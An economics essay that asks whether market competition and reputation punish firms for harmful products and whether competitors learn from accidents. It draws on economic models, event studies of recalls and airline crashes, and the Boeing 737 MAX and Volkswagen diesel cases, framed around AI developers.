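# Whether markets correct harmful products, and whether AI developers learn from each other's mistakes

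## The argument that competition removes harmful products

In a market economy, the firm that sells a product makes most of the decisions about its safety. Governments inspect some goods and ban others, and courts hear complaints afterwards, but nobody outside the firm approves a typical kitchen knife, haircut or piece of software before it goes on sale. Many economists think the danger is limited because a firm that harms people should lose money. Its buyers leave, its investors sell their shares, the injured sue, and competitors who see the failure try not to repeat it. Market selection is the general process by which firms that serve buyers badly lose money and shrink or close, while others grow.

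The argument is relevant to aircraft, cars, fuel, banks and nuclear plants, and recently to companies that develop artificial intelligence. It contains two claims, that a firm will suffer for the harm it causes and that the rest of the industry will learn from it. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, every careless firm in an industry could in principle go bankrupt, but only after each had had the same accident.

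### Selection by profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave the idea its modern form. He disputed the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit, arguing that no firm can do so deliberately under uncertainty because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. He therefore looked at what happens to firms rather than at what their managers intend. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning, if any, lay behind their choices. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon all the remaining traffic is on that road, though no driver planned it.

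Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend the textbook assumption that firms maximise returns. He argued that a business whose habits happen to produce good returns acquires the resources to expand, while one whose habits do not can keep going only if somebody adds resources from outside. He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised returns. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, reports that evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of profit maximisation both now cite the article in support of their views.

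The argument is attractive for dangerous goods because it requires only that firms differ in how much harm they do and that the more harmful ones earn less. It can hold even if no manager cares about safety.

Alchian himself was more guarded. He wrote that a firm's survival depends on its position relative to its actual competitors, as in a race where the fastest runner wins even if all of them loaf. If every seller in an industry uses the same dangerous component, it puts none of them at a disadvantage, and buyers have no safer firm to switch to. Long survival doesn't prove merit either. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still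 be playing. A firm that has gone decades without an accident may also have been lucky, particularly if the accident it risks is rare.

In a 1957 book, Gary Becker applied the argument to racial discrimination, a harm that many people blamed on markets. He treated prejudice as a taste for which the employer pays. His later encyclopedia entry, *Discrimination, Economic*, explains that an employer who refuses to hire members of some group gives up workers whose pay has fallen below what they produce. Less prejudiced rivals can hire them and profit. If the group is small and there are enough such rivals, they will employ all of its members and the pay gap may nearly vanish. Becker expected more discrimination where a union rule or a minimum wage keeps the group's pay from falling, because turning its members away then costs the employer nothing. He conceded that discrimination persisted, and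 at times flourished, in competitive economies.

*Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* (Pager, 2016) was the first direct test of the prediction that discriminating firms fail. Research assistants of different races applied for jobs in 2004 with identical résumés, and Pager checked in 2010 which of the employers were still in business (IndustryWeek, *Companies That Discriminate Fail (Eventually)*). Just over a third of those that had discriminated had gone out of business, roughly double the rate among the others, and the difference remained after she controlled for size, sales and industry (The American Conservative, *Do Businesses Pay a Price for Racial Discrimination?*). Pager warned that prejudiced employers may simply manage badly in other ways too. IndustryWeek also cites a 2014 finding by Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner that companies with fewer women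 than their industry's average tend to survive less often. Reason reports a study by Sandra Black and Elizabeth Brainerd in which the gender pay gap narrowed in concentrated American industries as foreign trade exposed them to competition.

So there is evidence that competition removes discriminating employers, but slowly. In Pager's data, nearly two thirds of them were still in business after six years that included a financial crisis. Discrimination is also a favourable case for the argument, because the employer bears the cost from the first day. The seller of a dangerous product often saves money at first, and competition can remove that seller only if injuries to buyers lead to losses for the seller.

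### From the buyer's injury to the seller's loss

The most familiar way a harmful product reduces a firm's profits is through lost sales. An injured or disappointed buyer goes elsewhere and tells others, and the firm loses future sales to all of them. Investors can react sooner. A share is a claim on future profits, so its price should fall on the day shareholders learn of a serious defect, long before the last customer has left. Lenders may charge more interest, and directors who own shares have a personal reason to prevent such defects. But investors are mostly reacting, early and all at once, to the losses they expect buyers and courts to cause. If they expect neither to act, the harm itself gives them no financial reason to sell.

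Liability, the legal duty to pay damages, reaches further, since people who never bought the product can also sue. But it may not make products safer if buyers already know the risks. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out the standard model, in which a firm chooses a level of precaution x. Each unit costs c(x) to make and causes expected harm h(x), and more precaution raises the cost and lowers the harm. If the firm must compensate every victim, it bears both amounts. If it owes nothing, informed buyers will pay h(x) less for the product, so the firm still bears both. Either way, it does best by choosing the x that minimises c(x) + h(x), which is also the best level for society. This holds for a monopolist as much as for a competitive industry.

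For example, a safety guard might cost 3 and lower a machine's expected harm from 10 to 4. If the firm is liable for the harm, the guard saves it 6 in damages. If it isn't liable, buyers who can see the guard pay 6 more for the machine. The firm gains 3 in either case, so it fits the guard.

The argument depends on buyers being able to observe how much precaution a firm takes. Daughety and Reinganum note that if they cannot, and there is no liability, the firm spends nothing on safety, and sensible buyers expect this. The equivalence between strict liability and no liability also fails when each further unit does more damage than the last because harm builds up, as may happen with some medicines and foods. Buyers who will not be compensated then reduce what they will pay for every unit by the harm the last one does, so for the same output and precaution, a firm would earn more under strict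 liability than under no liability.

Alchian expected firms facing uncertainty to copy whatever the successful firms around them have in common. The optimistic argument extends this to failure. It holds that other firms can learn what to avoid from one firm's accident without having one themselves, so each kind of harm should happen only once in an industry.

Together, these arguments make a strong case. Firms expect to lose customers, capital and lawsuits if they are careless, so they take care beforehand. If a firm miscalculates, it shrinks, and the survivors learn from its mistake. The people who decide about safety also know the product best and have their own money at stake, which is true of few regulators.

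### What a reputation has to be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out how much future business a firm must stand to lose before the threat keeps it careful. They assumed that there are no courts, that managers place no value on honesty, and that buyers cannot judge quality above some minimum until they have paid. They also assumed, in the market's favor, that if a firm cheats one buyer, all buyers know by the next period and never trust it again.

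The threat of losing future sales does not keep a firm honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then earns nothing above its costs, so it has no future profit to lose. It will make a cheaper version, sell it at the price of a good one, and take the one-off gain. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum quality they can verify.

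Klein and Leffler's remedy is for buyers to pay a price above cost to keep the seller honest. They call the excess "protection money". The extra profit that a firm earns only while buyers trust it is its reputation premium. The firm keeps its promise as long as the present value of that profit exceeds the gain from cheating. They quote Adam Smith's observation that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because people trust them with precious metal. New firms cannot enter and undercut the premium, because buyers take a low price as a sign of low quality. They compete instead by spending money on things that lose their value if the firm loses its good name, such as advertising, an expensive sign, or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats.

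In the model, textbook price competition destroys the incentive for quality, and buyers are protected by the firm's fear of losing its profit. This is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that competition removes harmful products.

Klein and Leffler have buyers discover bad quality after one period. Many harms take far longer to appear, and when they do appear nobody may be able to say whose product caused them. Their condition extends easily to such cases. Let s be the yearly saving from skimping, m the yearly margin the firm earns while buyers trust it, and r the discount rate, at which the firm marks down future money. Let T be the year in which the harm comes to light and q the chance that somebody traces it to this firm. The firm keeps quality up if

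s(1 − (1+r)^−T)/r < q(m/r)/(1+r)^T

The left side is the present value of T years of savings. On the right, m/r is the value of a margin that would otherwise continue for ever. The firm loses it with probability q, and dividing by (1+r)^T discounts the loss, which comes T years later. With s = 1, m = 2 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the two sides have the following values.

| Harm comes to light after | Gain from skimping | Loss if tracing is certain (q = 1) | Loss if q = 0.3 |
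|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9 | 18.2 | 5.5 |
| 5 years | 3.8 | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 years | 6.1 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| 20 years | 8.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

A firm that skimps stands to lose twenty times what it gains if it expects discovery within a year. If the harm takes twenty years to show, the gain from skimping is nearly three times the expected loss even when discovery is certain, and more than nine times when the chance of tracing is 0.3. Skimping breaks even when (1+r)^T = 1 + qm/s, which is at about 11.5 years if tracing is certain and just under five years if q is 0.3. An impatient manager who discounts at 20 per cent, perhaps because he expects to have moved on, breaks even after six years even if tracing is certain.

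The numbers are only an illustration, and Klein and Leffler mention several things that would change them. The premium needed to keep a firm honest is higher when buyers forget a scandal or new buyers never heard of it. A firm that sells many products has more to lose if angry buyers abandon the whole range. A firm that knows it is making its last sales has no reason to protect its name, however large the premium used to be. If buyers also know when the firm will close, they will pay only for minimum quality in the final period. The firm then has no reason to protect its name in the period before that either, and the same reasoning removes trust from every earlier period.

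### Where the conditions fail

The formula implies that the argument needs four conditions. The harm must be prompt and visible, or T grows. Somebody must be able to trace it, or q falls. It must fall on the buyer, or the firm keeps the margin m after the harm is discovered. It must also be small enough for the firm to pay for.

How soon a buyer can judge a product depends on the kind of good. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and colleagues, gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer inspects before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose quality the buyer learns by using it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it. For example, a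 patient who recovers after an operation may never find out whether he needed it. Klein and Leffler's model concerns experience goods, for which T is short almost by definition.

Safety makes products harder to classify, because one product can belong to two classes. A buyer learns within a week whether a paint covers well, but may never learn whether its fumes harmed him. Dulleck and colleagues list petrol among ordinary goods, whose characteristics everyone knows. That is reasonable for petrol's effect on an engine, but much less so for the lead that refiners once added to it.

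The market argument may still hold for credence goods. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) proves that a market can settle into honest behaviour even when customers cannot judge the service, because they can infer from prices and market shares whether a seller has anything to gain by cheating. The proof shows that such outcomes are possible, but not how many real customers reason this way about a garage or a clinic.

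Tracing fails when an illness has several possible causes, or when many firms sell nearly identical products. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that if buyers cannot tell whose product was bad, the whole industry loses sales. With ten equal firms, each then bears only a tenth of the damage it does to trust. This has the same effect in the formula as setting q at 0.1, and the turning point comes after less than two years.

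Harm to third parties is a deeper problem for this argument. An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, so the price doesn't include it. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who has written a free-market textbook, uses a bakery as an example. If the ovens are noisy, the neighbours can bargain with the baker or accept free bread as compensation. If the smoke spreads over the whole city, there are too many victims to bargain with, but a city government can step in. Pollution that crosses every border is beyond any one government's authority, and if the damage is also decades away and experts dispute whether it will come, politicians have little reason to act. The essay puts catastrophic risk from AI in this last category.

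Customers do little to stop a bakery from polluting the air. Each of them may want a cleaner city, but one loaf makes no noticeable difference to the air, and the bakery that spends nothing on filters sells cheaper bread. Competition therefore favors the dirtier bakery, which has lower costs and grows. Liability can correct this if the victims are able to sue and to prove which firm harmed them.

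The amount a firm can lose is also limited, however much harm its product does. In the worked example, the firm's reputation is worth m/r, or 20, so a boycott can take no more than that. Damages can exceed the reputation premium, but the firm cannot pay more than it owns. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay for all the harm it may cause, and Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in 1986. Suppose a firm with assets of 100 runs a 1 per cent risk each year of an accident that would do damage of 1,000. The expected harm is 10 a year, but the firm expects to pay only 1, because it can lose no more than its 100. A precaution that costs 5 a year and removes the risk would benefit society, but a firm that considers only its own accounts will decline it. The problem is worst for tail risks, small chances of very large losses, where the firm that runs the risk also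 reports higher profits in every year without an accident, as banks did before 2008.

### Why lessons reach other firms slowly

Accidents at one firm affect its competitors in two ways that people often confuse. A reputational spillover is a gain or loss of trust at one firm caused by another firm's failure. Frightened buyers may avoid the whole industry or switch to a rival. An information spillover is knowledge that one firm gains and others can use without paying for it. Either can occur without the other. Passengers may avoid every airline after a crash that teaches engineers nothing, and engineers may learn a great deal from a fault at another company that the public never hears about. The claim that rivals learn is about information, so the evidence for it has to be a measurable change in their safety record or practice after an accident elsewhere, not a fall in their share prices.

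Information of this kind is expensive to produce and cheap to copy, so firms produce too little of it. Suppose that investigating the cause of an accident costs 10, and that the answer is worth 4 to each of five firms. The investigation would bring the group benefits of 20, but a firm that paid for it alone would lose 6. The five could split the cost and pay 2 each, but a firm that refused would still get the answer free while the other four paid 2.5 each. If each firm waits for the others, nobody investigates. Preventing this takes a trade body with the power to collect dues, or a public investigator.

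The firm that had the accident is often the exception, since it may need the answer badly enough to pay the full 10 by itself. But it has reasons not to publish what it finds. A candid report would help the lawyers of the injured, as well as competitors who would otherwise have had to make the same mistake or pay for the same inquiry. The firm with the most to tell therefore has the strongest reasons to keep quiet, especially after a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because no outsider is asking about it. A firm can also misread its own near misses. Alchian observed that trial and error works only if one can class each trial as a success or a failure, and a flight that lands safely after a close call looks like a success in the accounts.

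Publishing a finding does not ensure that other firms can use it, either. In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal coined the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. A company that has never employed a metallurgist will learn little from a rival's report on metal fatigue. Copying successful firms is no substitute, because the precautions that kept them out of trouble are usually the least visible thing about them.

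A firm that can learn from a competitor's accident may still be unwilling to act on it. Its manager may understand the accident perfectly, but calculate that making the same change in his own plant would cost money this year to prevent something that may not happen for twenty years. The inequality above then applies to his decision, with his own values of s, T and q.

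## Boeing and Volkswagen after they were caught

A manager who weighs this year's saving against a later penalty needs to estimate how large the penalty will be. Economists have tried to measure it with event studies, which follow a company's share price around the day that bad news appears. The researcher works out how the share normally moves and subtracts that from how it moved on those days. The difference is called the abnormal return, and in principle it covers repairs, fines and lost customers together.

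### Share prices after recalls

One of the oldest results is also the most favourable to the market argument. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, studied drug and car recalls and concluded that shareholders lost far more than the recalls themselves cost. Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, cites their estimate that a company's value fell by twelve times the direct cost. If that is right, investors expect a recall to damage a firm's reputation as well as its finances. Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, an undergraduate thesis that reviews the car studies, reports that Jarrell and Peltzman examined 63 car recalls and found an average fall of 2.48 per cent over eleven trading days. Shares in rival carmakers fell too, so careful firms got no reward from a competitor's recall.

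Carmakers recall vehicles so often that the recalls' effects on share prices overlap. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in a paper also called *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reclassified the car data and kept only the 29 recalls with no others close in time. The average loss shrank to 0.31 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and only one of the recalls significantly moved its company's share price. The study found no effect on rivals' shares.

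Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied how share prices responded to surprise recalls. They started with 147 major recalls by American carmakers in four two-year periods between 1967 and 1983, and excluded every one that the Wall Street Journal had hinted at beforehand, which left 91. Shares fell by 0.64 per cent over the day of the announcement and the day before, then rose by 1.11 per cent over two days about a week later. Of the four periods, the fall was significant only in 1977–78, when the federal safety agency was so active that companies recalled more cars than they built. The share price rose on the news in about 40 per cent of cases, so a manager who watched only a few of his own company's recalls could easily conclude that investors did not mind them.

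More recent studies have produced differing results. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* covers 1,460 American recalls across many industries between 1990 and 2014, and reports significant falls in share prices, with short-lived gains for rivals. Stephan's own sample of 201 car recalls between 1980 and 2016, each of more than 250,000 vehicles, shows an average effect on share prices very close to zero. The two results are compatible if the penalty differs between industries, or if investors in carmakers now treat recalls as a normal cost of business. Neither supports a general rule that a recall reduces a company's market value by twelve times the recall's cost.

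Even a penalty that large may give a firm too little reason to prevent defects. Jovanovic models a firm whose buyers cannot see how much care it takes, and fits the model to recalls and share prices in the transport-equipment industry from 1978 to 2007. In the fitted model, reputation makes up 8.3 per cent of a firm's value. A firm takes more care the longer it has gone without a recall, because its reputation is worth more. It takes the least care just after a recall, when it has the least to lose, which is the opposite of learning from a mistake. Buyers get only about a quarter of the benefit they would get if they could write the firm's level of care into a contract. To close that gap, a government would have to tax each recall at 60 per cent of the average firm's value and pay firms a steady subsidy in return. The exact figures depend on a very simplified model of the market.

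A falling share price also doesn't show who investors expect to punish the company. When the dangerous side effects of several drugs became known in the early 1960s, shares fell across the American drug industry. But sales of other drugs held up, and shares in European makers that did little business in America did not fall. American shares probably fell because investors expected stricter and more expensive testing rules.

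Bromiley and Marcus tried to separate these sources of loss for the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. A federal investigation had counted 27 deaths. They estimated that fixing the tank before sale would have cost $11 to $23 a car in 1981 dollars. Ford saved $16.5 million to $34.5 million by not fixing the tank in 1.5 million cars, and earned another $12.4 million to $20.1 million by launching sooner. After lawsuits that cost $23.6 million to $33.6 million, Ford had a net gain of $5.3 million to $21 million.

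The recall of 1978 turned that gain into a loss. Its estimated cost was between $33.8 million and $150.8 million. Buyers did react, since the higher figure includes $98 million for lost sales and for bonuses that Ford paid dealers to keep selling the car. But when Ford designed the tank, it could not know whether there would be a recall. Bromiley and Marcus write the expected gain from a defect as G = I − P × C, where I is the extra income from selling the car unrepaired, P is the chance of a recall and C is its cost. The defect is profitable if P is below 16 per cent using the low figures for income and cost, or below 14 per cent using the high ones.

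### Passengers after crashes

The market should discipline an airline after a crash more easily than a manufacturer after a recall. A crash becomes public within hours, everyone knows which airline was flying, and most of the victims are customers. Airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of an accident but not against losing passengers afterward, so any discipline has to come largely from people choosing not to fly with them.

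*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared American airlines' traffic after fatal crashes with the traffic expected without them. It found little or no drop in demand before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. The airlines' shares fell by about 1 per cent, which was statistically significant but very small compared with the total cost of a crash to society. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, describes the drop in demand as temporary and equal to 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic. He adds that this may understate the damage, since an airline might cut its fares after a crash to keep its passengers.

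Passengers in Taiwan reacted more strongly. Savage reports a study of the years 1981 to 1999, which found that an airline lost about 22 per cent of its monthly traffic for two and a half months after a crash. Other, safer airlines also lost about 5 per cent for a time, so some passengers evidently stopped flying altogether.

*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) gives the market argument more support. Mitchell and Maloney separated crashes that were the airline's fault from those that were not, such as crashes caused by air traffic control. Shares fell significantly, by around 2 per cent, only when the airline was to blame, so investors apparently took fault into account. Part of the loss came from higher insurance premiums for airlines at fault. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, doubt that such share price movements change anyone's behaviour. They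 also found large swings in share prices after accidents, but attributed them to airline shares being used as short-term investments.

A loss of 2 per cent is a real incentive if managers expect it, but an airline in financial trouble might risk it, because cutting training and maintenance saves money immediately and a crash may not happen for years. Savage notes that passengers recognise notoriously dangerous airlines, some of which have had to shrink or close. But passengers cannot rank ordinary airlines by safety, because crashes are too rare and airlines think it unseemly to advertise that a competitor crashes more often. As a result, mainstream airlines cannot charge more for being safer, and their safety records are usually too similar for statisticians to tell apart.

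### How Boeing came to sell the 737 MAX

Boeing's case differs from these because the fault was in the aircraft, and because Boeing sells to airlines rather than passengers. Boeing and its European competitor Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with new engines that would burn about 15 per cent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken most of a decade to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer for years, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks Boeing had committed to putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. It called the result the 737 MAX.

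The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres this made the nose tend to rise more than on earlier 737s. Boeing corrected the tendency with software called MCAS, which swivelled the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pointing too steeply into the airflow. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software would push the nose down in level flight, then push it down again a few seconds after the pilot had corrected it.

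Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and switch off the motor within seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020. Boeing still left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had a commercial reason to present the MAX as flying like the earlier 737, because airlines wanted to avoid paying for simulator training. The committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training.

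The first sign of trouble was a near miss on 28 October 2018, when a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Bali to Jakarta began to pitch up and down almost immediately after takeoff. Advisor Perspectives' *When Accountants Design Aircraft* (2022), a review of Peter Robison's book *Flying Blind*, describes passengers screaming and an off-duty pilot coming forward to the cockpit. The crew switched off the tail motor and landed safely, but according to Indonesian investigators, their entry in the maintenance log did not mention the switches they had used. The next crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning, and all 189 people on board died. Even a good system for sharing incident reports between airlines would have had only a few hours to warn that crew.

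Boeing's shares fell by about 7 per cent that day. By the start of March 2019 they had risen to a record high, although Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and was working on new software. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had estimated that without a correction the MAX might have another 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

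### What the crashes cost Boeing

China grounded the MAX the next day and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion to compensate airlines that could not use or receive their aircraft. The rest came from slowing and stopping production. Almost all of this cost resulted from the grounding. If regulators had left the decision to airlines and passengers, some airlines would probably have parked their aircraft, but Boeing could have kept delivering to the others.

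The legal penalties were much smaller. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA for about $2.5 billion, most of which was compensation for airlines. The fine was $243.6 million, just over 1 per cent of Boeing's estimate of its total costs. After further litigation, the Justice Department agreed in 2025 to drop the prosecution in a deal worth about $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the case that November. Boeing's board had removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million.

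The manufacturers' own annual counts show what happened to the business. They cover passenger and cargo jets of all sizes.

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2021 | 340 | 611 | 36% |
| 2022 | 480 | 661 | 42% |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
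| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

Boeing clearly lost ground to Airbus, which has delivered more aircraft than Boeing every year since the second crash. But deliveries mostly measure how many aircraft Boeing was able or allowed to hand over. The pandemic reduced deliveries in 2020 and 2021. They also fell in 2024 after a new failure, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA then capped MAX production at 38 a month, and a strike later stopped the assembly lines for seven weeks.

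Orders are a better guide to what buyers wanted. In 2018 Boeing won 893 orders after cancellations, while Airbus won 747. In 2020, with the MAX grounded and airlines short of money, customers cancelled orders for more than 600 MAX jets. By 2025 Boeing was ahead again, with 1,173 net orders that year to Airbus's 889.

### Why airlines kept ordering

Airlines had few alternatives. At the end of 2018 Boeing had unfilled orders for about 4,700 737s and was delivering 580 a year, an eight-year backlog. The queue for the A320 family was about ten years long. An airline that cancelled its MAXs in 2019 would have joined the end of that queue, then retrained its pilots and mechanics on an unfamiliar aircraft. It might also have lost its deposits, unless Boeing's delay was long enough for the contract to allow cancellation. Most airlines preferred to wait and claim compensation.

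Long order books also delay the effect on a planemaker when buyers do leave. A restaurant that poisons its customers loses business by the next evening, but a planemaker that wins no orders for a year still has years of work, and can use that time to repair its reputation or cut its prices.

Airlines had another reason to support Boeing. With only two suppliers, they rely on competition between them to keep prices down, and would be worse off if either failed. In June 2019, while every MAX was grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020. Both could expect a good price because Boeing needed the business. A new competitor could make airlines less dependent on the two suppliers, but an airliner takes many years and many billions of dollars to develop. China's C919, which entered service in 2023, flies almost entirely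 within China.

The prospect of future profit keeps a firm honest only if its buyers can take that profit away. Two firms that share a market may earn a large margin because their customers have nowhere else to go, and in that case the margin gives them little reason to be careful. Passengers, who bore the risk, could put even less pressure on Boeing than airlines could. They buy seats from airlines, usually choose by price and time, and may not know which aircraft they will fly on until they board.

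### What Volkswagen's software did

Volkswagen's customers had many other carmakers to choose from, but the company's diesel cars mainly harmed other people. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Reducing these emissions costs money, and may use more fuel or require the driver to refill a tank of cleaning fluid. From about 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that never turned. The software ran the full emission controls during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American law allowed. About 11 million cars contained the software.

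Drivers of the rigged Volkswagen diesels got good mileage and performance and breathed little more of the exhaust than anyone else in the street. Buyers had little reason to look for the fraud and no means to detect it. Rival carmakers, who routinely buy and dismantle each other's cars, did not expose it either. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, uncovered it while trying to show European regulators that diesels could be clean under strict American rules. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars with measuring equipment in the boot, and they found that a BMW mostly stayed within the emissions limit while two Volkswagens exceeded it many times over.

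The researchers published their results in May 2014 without accusing anyone of cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, which did not solve the problem. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after American regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesels. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days, and its chief executive resigned.

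Volkswagen has put the total cost of its emissions scandal at more than €32 billion. The largest part was a 2016 settlement in the United States worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. Criminal and civil penalties of $4.3 billion followed in January 2017, and German prosecutors collected €1 billion in 2018. The amounts depended little on the number of cars. Claims and penalties in the United States came to more than $30,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars there. Europe had about 8.5 million of the cars, but its regulators and owners had weaker legal powers, and a 2020 group settlement with about 245,000 German owners cost only €830 million.

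Volkswagen lost much less business than Boeing. The group delivered 10.1 million vehicles in 2014 and 9.9 million in 2015. In 2016, the first full year after the scandal, it delivered 10.3 million and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. Deliveries reached almost 11 million in 2019. Sales fell in the United States, where the Volkswagen brand sold about 367,000 cars in 2014 and 323,000 in 2016, partly because it had no diesels to sell. Volkswagen's shares had returned to their pre-scandal price by the end of 2017.

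Many European buyers switched from diesel to petrol cars but kept buying from Volkswagen. Diesel's share of new car sales in the European Union fell from about half in 2015 to less than a third in 2019, as cities announced bans and owners worried about resale values.

### The cost to other carmakers

The scandal also damaged the reputations of companies that had not written the software. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, a 2019 working paper by Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, estimated how many cars BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart would have sold in the United States without the scandal. It compared German makers with others and used a model of demand to separate three effects. Volkswagen's German rivals should have gained from buyers leaving Volkswagen, and any firm that sold diesels should have lost from buyers leaving diesel. A loss of trust in German engineering would affect German firms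 whatever engines they sold. The paper concluded that this loss of trust outweighed the gain from customers leaving Volkswagen, and that the other German makers lost roughly 100,000 sales, worth around $5 billion. Internet searches and social media comments also showed attitudes to German cars worsening.

This reputational spillover was poorly targeted as a punishment for high emissions, since the BMW had passed most of the American road test. Buyers knew which country a car came from but not how much it polluted, so they used its nationality to judge its emissions. A company that can lose sales because of fraud by another company from its country has some reason to watch its competitors, but less reason to spend money on being cleaner than they are.

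Tests soon showed that high emissions on the road were common among diesel cars. In 2016 the British government tested 37 popular diesel models and found no other maker using software like Volkswagen's, but the newest cars it tested averaged about six times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. European rules let carmakers turn down emissions controls to protect the engine, and many did so in ordinary weather. The European Court of Justice later interpreted that exception much more narrowly.

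Other manufacturers faced legal action. Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay about $800 million in the United States in 2019, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2022. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed in 2020 to pay $2.2 billion to American authorities and owners, without admitting wrongdoing. BMW paid a German fine of only €8.5 million, after prosecutors found that it had installed the wrong software in some cars by mistake.

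The clearest evidence against competition as a remedy came from the European Commission in 2021. It found that between 2009 and 2014 Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do it. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, and spared Daimler because it had revealed the agreement. A new European test that measured emissions on the road, compulsory for new models from September 2017, changed the firms' behaviour, and later diesels were far cleaner.

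### Whether cutting corners is competitive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Boeing and Volkswagen to argue that cutting corners is often competitive. They make the argument in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in answer to a reader who hopes that reckless AI companies will also be incompetent. Both manufacturers were under pressure to bring high-performing products to market sooner and more cheaply than their rivals. Both paid large settlements and are still giants, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think it obvious that a culture of cutting corners has made either less competitive.

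Recklessness didn't stop Boeing or Volkswagen from competing. Boeing won thousands of orders for the MAX before the public had heard of MCAS, and Volkswagen sold its diesels for seven years. Both companies also stayed in business after they were caught. It is much less clear that cutting corners left them better off than competing honestly would have. There is good evidence of lasting competitive damage to Boeing at least, which lost more than $35 billion between 2019 and 2024, some of it because of the pandemic and its defence contracts, and had to raise over $20 billion from shareholders in 2024.

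The size of the losses suggests that both firms made bad bets. Giving the Southwest discount on all 4,700 of the 737s on order in 2018 would have cost Boeing $4.7 billion, about a quarter of Boeing's own estimate of the cost of the grounding. Volkswagen's €32 billion comes to about €2,900 for each car with the software. If equipment that met the rules had cost €300 more per car, an illustrative figure, cheating would have been worth the risk only if the chance of exposure was below about 10 per cent. Volkswagen's managers may well have believed that it was. For years no regulator had tested their cars on the road, and the engineers who eventually did were not looking for fraud.

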